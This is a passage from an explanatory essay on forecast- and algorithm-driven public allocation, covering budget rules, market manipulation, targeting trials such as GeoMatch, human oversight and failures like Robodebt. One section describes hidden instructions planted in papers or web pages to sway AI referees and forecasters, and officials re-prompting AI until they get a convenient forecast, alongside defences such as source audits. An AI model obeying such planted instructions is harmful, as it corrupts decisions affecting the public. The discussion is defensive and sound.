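By 1990 the forecast for the following year implied cuts of about $85 billion, or roughly a third of the spending that was not exempt. Congress replaced the system instead of accepting the cuts. The new law capped annual spending bills and required Congress to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefits. These rules still relied on estimates, but they applied to decisions Congress controlled rather than to the deficit, which a recession can raise whatever Congress does.

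A government that ties money to a forecast today could reduce these problems by having an independent body make the forecast and by correcting for errors later. If a city's deficit turned out $6 million above the forecast, for instance, the next year's limit could fall by $6 million. This removes much of the benefit of an optimistic forecast, though a mayor about to leave office might still prefer to leave the lower limit to a successor. The automatic cuts also have to be small enough that politicians would rather accept them than repeal the law.

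AI gives officials a new way to choose a convenient forecast, because they can rephrase a question until they like the answer. If a system's deficit forecasts vary randomly with a standard deviation of $5 billion, the lowest of ten will on average be almost $8 billion below the mean. To prevent this, officials should use the same model and prompt that were used in shadow running, decide in advance how many forecasts to generate, and publish all of them.

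### False information for the forecaster

An outsider may be able to move a forecast by changing what the forecaster reads. AI forecasters can use prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events, but many of those markets are small. An analysis in Asterisk (2026) covers 1,710 markets on policy outcomes, with $1.42 billion in total trading. Most of the money was in a few famous markets, and the median market had only about $30,000 in trading. A contractor who would receive $1 million if a price passed 40% could afford to lose a lot of money pushing it there. Supporters of markets reply that other traders can profit by correcting a false price. That is a good defence in a busy market, but in a small one there may be no traders who notice the false price.

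Suspicion of manipulation can be harmful even when nobody cheats. In the experiment in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers who merely suspected manipulation trusted the market less and chose worse policies.

Bettors can also pressure the sources used to settle bets. In 2026 people threatened journalists to make them change coverage that can determine how a market pays out. Other markets depend on online counts that fake accounts could inflate. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* found bets on viewing hours and AI leaderboards. Castle, which has a commercial interest in the subject, also describes suspicions about a song's streams in June 2026 but says there is no public proof that the streams were linked to a bet. A public payment triggered by such a count would have the same weakness.

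A language model that reads the web can also come across planted false reports or hidden instructions addressed to it. *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* analyses academics who hide instructions in their papers to get better reviews from AI. In its model, when the chance of detection is intermediate, only academics with weak papers take the risk, so a hidden instruction is evidence that the paper is weak. An agency could similarly stop using any source in which it finds a hidden instruction.

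An agency can restrict a forecaster to approved sources to keep out false reports, but the system might then miss a local report of a breached embankment, which is the kind of information it is meant to find. The agency can also keep a copy of every page the system reads and repeat the forecast with each source left out. If leaving out one page lowers the forecast from 45% to 25%, a person should check that page before the agency releases any money. Leaving out one source at a time would not catch a false story that appears on five websites, so someone also has to check where the reports came from. None of these checks will reveal information that an insider has withheld, which is a particular problem when AI companies supply the evidence about their own systems.

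### What the remedies cost

Colombia responded to the manipulation by introducing a new questionnaire and a secret formula in 2003. The current score uses machine learning, according to the IDB. The Colombian digital-rights group Karisma (2025) reports that the algorithm is still confidential. Secrecy makes it harder for officials to work out which answers to falsify, but it also makes it harder for families to find out why they lost their benefits. According to Privacy International, Colombia's Constitutional Court had already found in 2001 that people lacked adequate means to challenge their classification.

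A secret formula can also leak, or people can work it out from the decisions it produces. Björkegren and colleagues cite a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to decipher a lender's algorithm and then took $30,000 in a day. A better compromise is to tell each family which facts produced its score and let independent auditors examine the full formula. An agency that can make its rule robust to gaming, as in Kenya, has less reason to keep it secret.

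Some measures are harder to fake than others. For example, a household can hide a television more easily than a river authority can hide a flood. Using many measures also helps, because a single false answer then changes the result less. According to a presentation by Pabon, Colombia's newer score has this advantage over the previous version, in which a few variables carried much of the weight. But families will find the newer score harder to understand and correct. Payments that change gradually with the score reduce the reward for small lies, since moving from 48 to 47 would bring only slightly more money. They do not suit a benefit such as health insurance, which people either have or lack.

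Independent forecasters have less reason to be optimistic, but a government can still influence their forecasts through the assumptions it supplies. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility has to base its forecasts on stated government policy, so for more than a decade it included planned rises in fuel duty that ministers kept cancelling.

Random checks work against both applicants and officials. Suppose a false claim is worth *G*, officials check a fraction *q* of claims, and anyone they catch loses the money and pays a fine *F*. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

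*q* > *G*/(*G* + *F*)

For a $500 benefit and a $2,000 fine, checking just over 20% of claims is enough to make a false claim lose money on average. A higher fine would allow fewer checks but do more harm when inspectors make mistakes. If they check 2,000 honest families and wrongly accuse 2%, 40 families will face a $2,000 fine they don't owe. Choosing claims at random at least avoids singling out disabled people or single mothers, which critics accused the French risk score of doing.

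People who do not work for the officials must do the checks that are meant to catch dishonest ones. A national agency could re-interview a random sample of households and compare their answers with the municipality's records. Auditors could telephone a sample of the patients whom hospitals removed from their lists and ask whether they still need treatment. An agency can also plot the number of families at each score every month and look for a jump at the cutoff. This costs almost nothing and would have revealed Colombia's problem in 1998. It cannot identify which families have false scores, so a jump should prompt an investigation and not an automatic loss of benefits.

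## Testing whether the system improves outcomes

An allocation system can have accurate forecasts and honest data and still leave people no better off. Suppose a city can give legal help to 100 of these 200 tenants:

| Tenants | Number | Chance of eviction without help | Chance with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 80% | 75% |
| Medium risk | 100 | 40% | 15% |

Helping the high-risk tenants would prevent five evictions, while helping the others would prevent 25. Giving help to the tenants at highest risk would therefore prevent fewer evictions, even if the forecasts ranked every tenant's risk correctly.

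Agencies often target help by risk because they can estimate it from records that predate the programme. To estimate who would gain most, they need to know how similar people fare with and without help, which usually takes a randomised trial. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) used data from five trials of policies including job training, grants to very poor families and changes to class sizes. In most of them, people at higher risk gained more on average, but individual gains varied widely in ways that risk did not explain. Targeting by expected gain worked much better when the researchers could estimate it accurately, but they simulated that accuracy by giving the model part of the outcome data in advance. The information collected in most of the trials was not enough for good estimates.

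A prediction also has no effect if nobody acts on it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which some employment caseworkers received a recommended programme for each jobseeker and largely ignored the recommendations. It also cites a six-year trial at Georgia State University, where a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. Those students got advice as well as predictions, so the predictions alone may not explain the increase.

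### Wisconsin's early-warning system

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimates each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, using more than 40 facts about the pupil, school and district. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked its predictions for about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

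To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared pupils whose scores were just above or below the cutoff for the high-risk label. These pupils were much alike, but schools were advised to help the high-risk ones first. The label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. *Social Prediction*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that the system "showed no effect". That is too strong, because the estimate is compatible with a large benefit as well as with no effect. The estimate also covers only pupils near the cutoff.

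The scores also ranked some pupils in the wrong order. They underestimated everyone's chance of graduating, but especially that of White pupils. Among pupils whose actual chance was 80%, White pupils had scores of around 35% and others around 60%. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have helped White pupils before equally vulnerable classmates.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could have targeted help just as well using only information about schools and districts. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and once the researchers knew a pupil's school environment, individual data did little to help them identify future dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting schools would also be "much more actionable". A state can send teachers or money to a struggling school, but a counsellor given a pupil's risk score still has to work out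 what that pupil needs. The researchers warn against assuming that the same holds in places such as New York City.

### When to target schools instead of pupils

*Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) turns this idea into a general model. In the model, an agency can either pay for individual predictions and help the people who need it most, or skip them and help whole schools, neighbourhoods or hospitals.

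Suppose two cities each have five schools of 100 pupils, and half of each city's pupils need tutoring. In the unequal city, 90% of pupils need it in one school, and 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% in the others. In the equal city, 50% need it in every school. In both cities, predictions of which pupils need tutoring are perfectly accurate but cost a fifth of the budget.

| City | Places the full budget buys | Pupils in need reached by tutoring whole schools | Pupils in need reached by individual prediction |
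|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Unequal | 300 | 210 | 240 |
| Equal | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Equal | 300 | 150 | 240 |

Tutoring whole schools wins only in the unequal city with the small budget. Shirali and colleagues derive a formula that explains why. If need is spread evenly between the neediest and least needy of *M* schools, and the city can afford to tutor *K* of them, then the share of places that go to pupils in need is

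*n* + *d* × (*M* − *K*)/(*M* − 1)

Here *n* is the average share of pupils in need, and *d* is how far the neediest school is above that average. In the unequal city, *n* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.4, so the share is 90% if the budget covers one school and 70% if it covers three. Choosing schools at random would give a share of *n*. The second term is the benefit of knowing which schools are worst off, and it shrinks as the budget extends to better-off schools.

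The researchers also applied their model to real school districts, using household income as a proxy for need. Targeting districts did better around Los Angeles, where the districts are very unequal, and individual prediction did better in Utah. They assumed that prediction would cost a fifth of the budget and that staff in each district could leave out the best-off 30% of pupils.

Cheap AI forecasts weaken the case for targeting whole schools. In the first row of the table, individual targeting would reach 100 pupils instead of 80 if perfect predictions were free. The real gain would be smaller, because predictions contain errors and the city would still have to pay to collect data on every pupil, check the data and hear appeals.

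Even where prediction helps, improving it may be a poor use of money. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) finds that an agency gains more from being able to screen more people than from better predictions, unless its system explains either none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. In the model from *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025), high inequality or a large budget can make it better to allocate early on weaker predictions than to wait for better data.

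### How past allocations distort the data

Any test that uses past records depends on how officials produced them. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, show how accurate records can mislead. In their simplest model, one officer covers two districts where crime is equally common. Each day the officer picks a district at random, and each district's chance of being picked is proportional to the number of crimes already recorded there. If the officer finds a crime, it goes on the record. Any crime in the other district that day goes unrecorded.

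Suppose districts A and B each start with one record, so the officer has a 50% chance of going to A. If the officer goes there and finds a crime, A has two of the three records and a 67% chance of the next patrol. Finding a second crime there raises that chance to 75%. B cannot catch up unless the officer goes there, which has become less likely.

The split eventually settles, but where it settles depends on early luck. If A and B start with one record each, every long-run split is equally likely. If A starts with six records and B with four, A's long-run share averages 60%, but B still ends up with more patrols about a quarter of the time. Unlike in performative prediction, the patrols in this model change only the records. Crime stays equal in A and B throughout.

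A small real difference makes the drift worse. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the model eventually sends every patrol to B. In a simulation using estimated drug use in two parts of Oakland, California, a fair split of patrols would have been 57% to 43%, but the model again ended up sending them all to one area.

The correction is to discard more records from places that get more patrols. Let *s* be the share of patrols that go to A, and let *a* and *b* be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to A and B. The police drop each new record from A with probability *s* and each one from B with probability 1 − *s*. The average number of records they keep per patrol is then

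A: *s* × *a* × (1 − *s*)

B: (1 − *s*) × *b* × *s*

Both lines contain *s*(1 − *s*), so the police keep records from the two districts in the ratio *a* to *b*, however they split the patrols. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patrols go to A and 100 to B, and officers find crimes on 10% of visits to either district. They make 90 records in A and ten in B, and keep about nine from each. The split of patrols then drifts back towards 50:50.

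When Ensign and colleagues applied this correction to a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing system, its predictions fluctuated around the right split but remained noisy. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the original drift without removing it. The correction also assumes that officers and residents record crime equally well everywhere. If officers search people for drugs in one district and overlook drug use in another, dropping records according to patrol numbers will not fix the data. A benefits office that looks for fraud mainly in certain neighbourhoods would have the same problem.

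Sometimes the missing data concern people instead of places. An employer sees job performance only for the applicants it hired, and a court learns whether prisoners reoffend only if it releases them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Suppose a city lends rent money to 800 of 1,000 applicants, and 10% of the borrowers fail to repay. A model trained on those loans might predict a 10% failure rate for the other 200 if they look similar on paper. But the true rate could be 40% if staff turned them down because of something they learned in interviews, or 5% if staff were prejudiced against them. The city can't tell from its loan records which rate is right.

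Nobody sees how people who received help would have managed without it. Comparing them with people who got no help can mislead in the same way the flu figures did, because agencies tend to help those at higher risk.

### The Swiss trial of refugee placement

The strongest field evidence for algorithmic allocation comes from Switzerland, where the migration authority assigns each refugee to one of 26 cantons. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) tested GeoMatch, a tool they had developed, in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*. GeoMatch predicts how much of the next three years each refugee would spend employed in each canton, then recommends the placements that maximise total predicted employment. It uses only a few facts, such as age, family size, nationality and language, because the official register does not record education or work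 experience.

Between January 2020 and June 2023, a computer randomly gave each case (a person or family) either GeoMatch's recommendation or a canton chosen at random within the usual rules. The two groups had separate but identical quotas for each canton and group of nationalities, so GeoMatch could improve outcomes only by matching people to places better, not by sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs. Placement officers and refugees did not know which method had produced a recommendation. Officers could override recommendations, but followed about 97% of them in both groups.

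| Outcome | Comparison group | Gain with GeoMatch, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of first three years in work, all 2,000 cases | 22.3% | 2.2 (0.05 to 4.3) |
| The same, for cases placed in 2022–23 | 22.3% | 3.9 (1.1 to 6.7) |
| Any adult in work after three years, all cases | 47.7% | 5.2 (1.1 to 9.2) |
| Any adult held one job for at least six months, all cases | 40.2% | 5.6 (1.5 to 9.6) |

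The first result comes from the main test the researchers specified in advance, and its interval only just excludes zero. The larger gain in 2022–23 has a plausible explanation. The model was trained on employment data from before the pandemic, and in 2020–21 its ranking of the most promising cantons had almost no relation to where refugees found work. But the researchers had not planned to compare the two periods, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the overall result.

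GeoMatch is also cheap to run. The researchers estimate that it costs 50 Swiss francs (about $60) per adult and brings the government about 1,300 francs in net savings and taxes over three years, excluding the cost of developing it.

The trial compared GeoMatch with a lottery, because Switzerland's usual procedure for these cases takes little account of where a refugee might find work. The trial does not show that GeoMatch would outperform an officer who interviewed refugees and chose a canton for each. It also does not show whether the refugees earned more, since the register has no data on wages, or whether they liked where they lived. The Swiss system considers refugees' preferences only in narrow circumstances, such as close family ties.

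### Strict ranking and fixed shares

An average gain can hide large differences between groups, especially when money is short. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways of using a priority list. Under strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the most urgent category before moving to the next. The alternative gives each category a fixed share of the places.

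Suppose an agency sorts 300 people into three categories of 100. Group X makes up 90% of the most urgent category, 50% of the middle one and 10% of the least urgent. Group Y makes up the rest. The fixed shares are 50%, 30% and 20%.

| Method | Places | Group X served | Group Y served | X's rate ÷ Y's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 200 | 93% | 40% | 2.3 |
| Strict ranking | 100 | 60% | 7% | 9.0 |
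| Fixed shares | 200 | 83% | 51% | 1.6 |
| Fixed shares | 100 | 41% | 25% | 1.6 |

When the budget halves under strict ranking, the gap between the groups stays at 53 percentage points, but X's advantage grows from about 2:1 to 9:1. Moon and Guha prove that this relative gap can grow without limit as resources become scarcer. An agency that tests a system when its budget is large could therefore miss a disparity that appears after a budget cut.

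Fixed shares avoid that growth in this example, but with 100 places, half of the most urgent category gets no place. Many people would reasonably prefer strict ranking if the categories reflect real need, but if they are as distorted as Wisconsin's scores, an error in the scores leads to near-total exclusion under strict ranking.

### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that governments should presume a class of these systems to be illegitimate. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. The definition covers a risk score for a defendant awaiting trial, but not a system that sends police to a district or ranks schools.

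"Against Predictive Optimization" examines eight consequential uses of predictions to make decisions about people, and finds at least partial evidence for seven objections to each. A good prediction may not show which action would help. The predicted outcome may differ from what officials care about, and the people being assessed may differ from those in the training data. Some life events are hard to predict by any method. Technical fixes do not eliminate unequal accuracy between groups, proper appeals use up the savings from automation, and people change their behaviour to get a better score. The paper concludes that developers should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it, whereas critics have so far had to prove harm.

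The evidence from Wisconsin supports the first objection, and GeoMatch's weak results during the pandemic support the objection about changed conditions. But Wisconsin's system predicted dropout fairly well, so the objection that lives are unpredictable is stronger in some settings than in others.

Defenders reply that the system should be compared with how agencies allocate help now. Johnson and Zhang, as summarised by Wang and colleagues, argue that officials often write eligibility rules with vague goals and crude categories, such as a fixed income limit. They add that interest groups get their own members included, and that hardly anyone checks whether the rules work. Liu and colleagues adopt Johnson and Zhang's term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an agency would do without the model. Wang and colleagues answer that agencies could test their existing rules too, and that a simple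 formula often predicts about as well as machine learning.

These positions are compatible if developers carry the burden of proof and can meet it with a fair comparison with the existing method. GeoMatch has now passed such a test for employment. It was also easier to justify than many of the systems that Wang and colleagues criticise, because every refugee in the trial got a placement, whereas a bail score determines who stays in jail.

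### A sequence of tests

A city that wants to use an optimiser to choose which tenants get help could begin with a backtest, which applies the new method to past cases. A backtest is quick and can expose a bad system before it affects anyone. But the records cover only what happened under the old decisions, so analysts usually use a model to estimate what would have happened under the new ones.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates refugee placement in a world where no method could do better than chance. The usual backtest still estimated employment gains of about 60%, similar to those in published research. The optimiser favours options whose value the model overestimates, as happens when an agency picks the best-scoring of many programmes. Using separate data to choose the placements and to judge them did not solve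 the problem, because models fitted to the two datasets can make the same errors.

A safer backtest counts only the past cases where the old decision happened to match the new recommendation. It weights each case by one divided by the chance of that decision, so a family with a one-in-20 chance of its placement counts 20 times. This method requires past decisions to have been partly random, with known probabilities, and it is imprecise when few cases match. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) re-examined American refugee data with methods of this kind in response to the criticism. The estimated gains stayed similar in size and were statistically significant in most versions of the analysis.

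Even a sound method can overestimate the gains if conditions change. An early backtest of the Swiss approach predicted a gain of 11 percentage points in employment, but the closest figure from the trial was 4.6. The backtest had no nationality quotas and could place a whole year's arrivals at once, while the real system had to place each family without information about who would come next.

The city's next step is a shadow run, in which the optimiser processes live applications but nobody acts on its decisions. This shows whether the data arrive in time, how many decisions would change and which groups would lose. It also tests the predictions on local people, which a supplier's figures may not do. Liu and colleagues cite a widely used hospital model that missed 67% of patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. A shadow run can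 reveal such failures, but it cannot show whether the new allocations would prevent more evictions, because the city never makes them.

Only a randomised rollout directly tests whether the system improves outcomes. The city assigns each tenant's application by lottery to the old or the new method, gives both methods the same budget per applicant, and compares eviction rates. If 20% of applicants are evicted under the old method and 17% under the new one, the city needs about 2,600 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial that detects no difference, like the comparison in Wisconsin, doesn't settle whether the system improves outcomes.

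The rollout can give a wrong estimate if the groups affect each other. A tenant who keeps a flat through the new method may leave one fewer for somebody in the comparison group. The city could reduce this problem by assigning whole neighbourhoods to one method or the other, as the flood-cash trial did with villages, but it would need more people for an equally precise estimate. A trial also measures only one version of the system under one set of conditions. The Swiss researchers waited three years for each group's results, and by then better matching methods existed.

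If the new method does better, the city should keep a permanent random holdout, a small share of applicants who continue under the old method. Suppose 10,000 tenants apply each year and the holdout is 5%, or 500 people. If the benefit is still three percentage points, the holdout leads to about 15 extra evictions a year. One year's results would measure the benefit only to within about 3.6 points, but three years' results combined would narrow that to about 2.1. The holdout can therefore reveal a slow decline in the system's value but not a sudden failure.

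A holdout also provides cleaner data, as long as the old method assigns some of its places by lottery. The lottery helps some tenants the optimiser would not have chosen, so the city learns how they respond. Without the lottery, the optimiser's mistakes about people it never helps could go unnoticed for years.

Finally, the city should track some outcomes that it leaves out of both the objective and the optimiser's data. For tenants, these might include debt, overcrowding and how often children change schools. If evictions fall while overcrowding rises, the optimiser may be keeping families in homes that are too small for them. In Switzerland, permanent jobs were not part of GeoMatch's objective, but the share of cases with an adult on an open-ended contract after three years rose by 4.5 percentage points, which makes it less likely that the tool merely steered people into short-term work.

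Hidden measures cannot reveal harm that nobody thought to measure. Tracking more of them brings more false alarms, as repeated checks on a forecaster do, so the city should name the few that matter most before the rollout and treat a surprising change in any other as a reason to investigate. Hidden measures also stop being independent checks once managers earn bonuses for improving them.

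## Giving people the power to check, stop and appeal

A random holdout can show over several years that an allocation system has stopped helping people, but it doesn't help a tenant who loses a grant today because the city's records still list an old job. People need to be able to correct individual decisions, and to stop the whole system if it is making the same mistake about thousands of people.

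### Approval, monitoring and periodic review

Under approval, an official must agree to each decision before it takes effect. Under monitoring, decisions take effect automatically while an official watches the results and can stop the system. Under periodic review, officials or legislators reconsider the rule itself, including its thresholds and objective, at fixed intervals.

The practical form of human oversight depends on how often the system decides. A city that resets tolls every hour on 50 roads sets 438,000 prices a year. Spending five minutes on each would take 36,500 hours, the work of more than 20 full-time staff, mostly to review changes of a few cents. For hourly decisions, an official therefore needs to monitor totals and sudden jumps instead. In a housing office that decides 300 grants a month, one official could approve them all, spending half an hour on each, or 150 hours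 in total. An annual budget involves few decisions, but they affect everyone and depend on value judgements, so a council should review and vote on them.

How much harm a mistake does matters as well as how often it happens. Someone whose benefit is wrongly ended may lose their home, which is far worse than a driver being overcharged a few dollars in tolls. An agency with too many cases to approve individually can let its system grant payments automatically but require a person's approval to refuse, cut or reclaim one. This will lead to some overpayments, but it is sensible where a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful payment.

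### Whether human review catches mistakes

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets an agency blame its frontline staff when something goes wrong.

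Part of the difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's advice instead of checking other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid, although both groups' gauges showed the same information.

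Newer experiments with AI have found similar behaviour among professionals. In a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 people working in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in AI. Doctors who received sound advice from a language model scored 85% on diagnosis, compared with 73% for those whose advice contained errors in half of the cases.

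In the Swiss refugee trial, officers approved nearly every placement, whether GeoMatch or the lottery had produced it. A random canton within the rules was a legitimate result, so the officers were not necessarily careless, but their review did little to separate better placements from worse ones.

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff see a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculates from county records, and then decide whether to investigate. For a time, a software fault produced some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to disagree with it. Staff did not have to rely on the score alone, because they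 also had the caller's account and could look at the family's records. The study does not show whether they were right about which children were in danger.

Even a reviewer who catches many mistakes can leave a system less accurate, because reviewers also overturn correct decisions. Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if

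*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose reviewers correct 60% of wrong decisions and overturn 4% of correct ones. For every 1,000 decisions:

| Wrong before review | Corrected | Wrongly overturned | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 32 | 112 |
| 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 |

The same reviewers improve the poor system and make the good one slightly worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a compatible pattern across 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but when the people were more accurate than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. An agency with an accurate system should therefore direct its reviewers to cases where they have information the system lacks, or where a mistake would do most harm.

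### What reviewers need

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a formula to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that staff lacked time, feared their supervisors' reaction and believed the computer was objective.

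Giving staff more time helps only if they also have independent information. A reviewer who sees just the score and the data behind it can check the arithmetic, but won't discover that the data are out of date. In benefit cases, the most useful independent source is often the applicant, so reviewers need to be able to phone applicants and accept documents from them. Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the system's. In an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), steps like this one reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, although participants liked them less.

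Reviewers need the authority to change a result themselves, and their managers should not count disagreement with the system as an error. Managers should not set a target for overrides either, because staff would change correct decisions to meet it. An agency can measure the quality of review directly by mixing test files with known answers into the normal work. If reviewers correct 30 of 50 planted mistakes, their estimated catch rate is 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. The test also needs files without mistakes, because otherwise a reviewer who overturned everything would get a perfect score.

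### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, replaced most human checks with a simple formula. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who notes that it was "not technically an AI system". The royal commission that investigated Robodebt described it as a set of rigid business rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

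Australian benefits depend on a person's actual income in each fortnight. Robodebt compared the income people had declared with the pay their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software spread the pay evenly over the period the employer had given, which could be a whole year.

Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She owes nothing, but the software averages her pay over the full year and treats it as $500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $100, the software calculates that she received $200 too much in every fortnight on benefits and bills her $2,600. The real scheme could add a 10% penalty.

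According to the commission's overview, in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), officials had compared the same two sets of figures long before Robodebt. When the figures didn't match, an officer would check the file and contact the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. Robodebt was meant to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. Its designers left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

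Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the agency's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the agency, so it could have expected to calculate most debts by averaging.

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Some people went without food and some died by suicide as a result, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

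The scheme lasted partly because officials hid its legal problem. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how the government assessed income would not change. Ministers also wanted the savings, since the package that included Robodebt was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

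Appeals did not stop Robodebt either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme continued despite several official inquiries and many tribunal decisions against income averaging. A successful appeal cancelled one person's debt, but the agency kept using the same rule for everyone else.

In November 2019, as a test case in the Federal Court was ending, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the averaged debts to zero, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The commission later uncovered evidence that reopened the case. In June 2026 a judge approved a new settlement and called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration" (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia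 (Robodebt settlement)*). About 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings the government had expected from the whole package.

### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas also used a plain formula. It set how many hours of help at home disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Until 2016, nurses assessed each person and set the hours using their judgement. Under the new system, a nurse asked more than 200 questions, and software used about 60 of the answers to sort people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

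*What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Lecher, 2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed. Her care fell from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. Of the roughly 8,000 people in the programme, thousands lost hours while others gained some.

Some of the cuts came from programming errors. The contractor's software failed to account for diabetes and coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Other mistakes came from the questionnaire, as when an assessor recorded no foot problems for an amputee because the person had no foot.

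The errors lasted because the people who could have noticed them could not act. Nurses could see that someone needed more help, but they could no longer change the hours and could not explain the result. Recipients did not know which answers had reduced their care, so they did not know what to dispute. The coding errors became known only after Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and its lawyers could question the people who knew how the system worked.

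In May 2018 a state judge barred Arkansas from using the formula because the state had adopted it without giving the public proper notice. The ruling did not decide whether a formula could set hours fairly. The state introduced a different assessment in 2019.

### Grant checks in South Africa

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to adults with little or no income. People must apply online, and the social security agency, SASSA, checks them automatically every month. It refuses anyone whose bank account has received more than R624 that month, and it searches government databases for signs of other income or support. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), a legal scholar treats the case as a warning about AI. But as the High Court described them, the checks compare deposits with a limit and look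 for names in databases, which simple rules can do without AI.

In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled against the system in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). The bank check counted every deposit as income, including one-off gifts and money that people were holding for someone else. The databases were out of date and could list people as active students or taxpayers long after they had stopped studying or paying tax. Applicants could appeal but could not submit new evidence, so the appeal relied on the same information that had caused the mistake.

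Nobody has a firm count of the people wrongly refused. The groups that brought the case cited a 2021 estimate that old employment data might be excluding 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that they later told the appeal court that the databases had a 33% error rate and that SASSA rejected 99% of appeals. These are one side's figures, and the court has not yet ruled on them. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, but new rules also lowered the income limit in April, so the checks cannot explain the whole fall.

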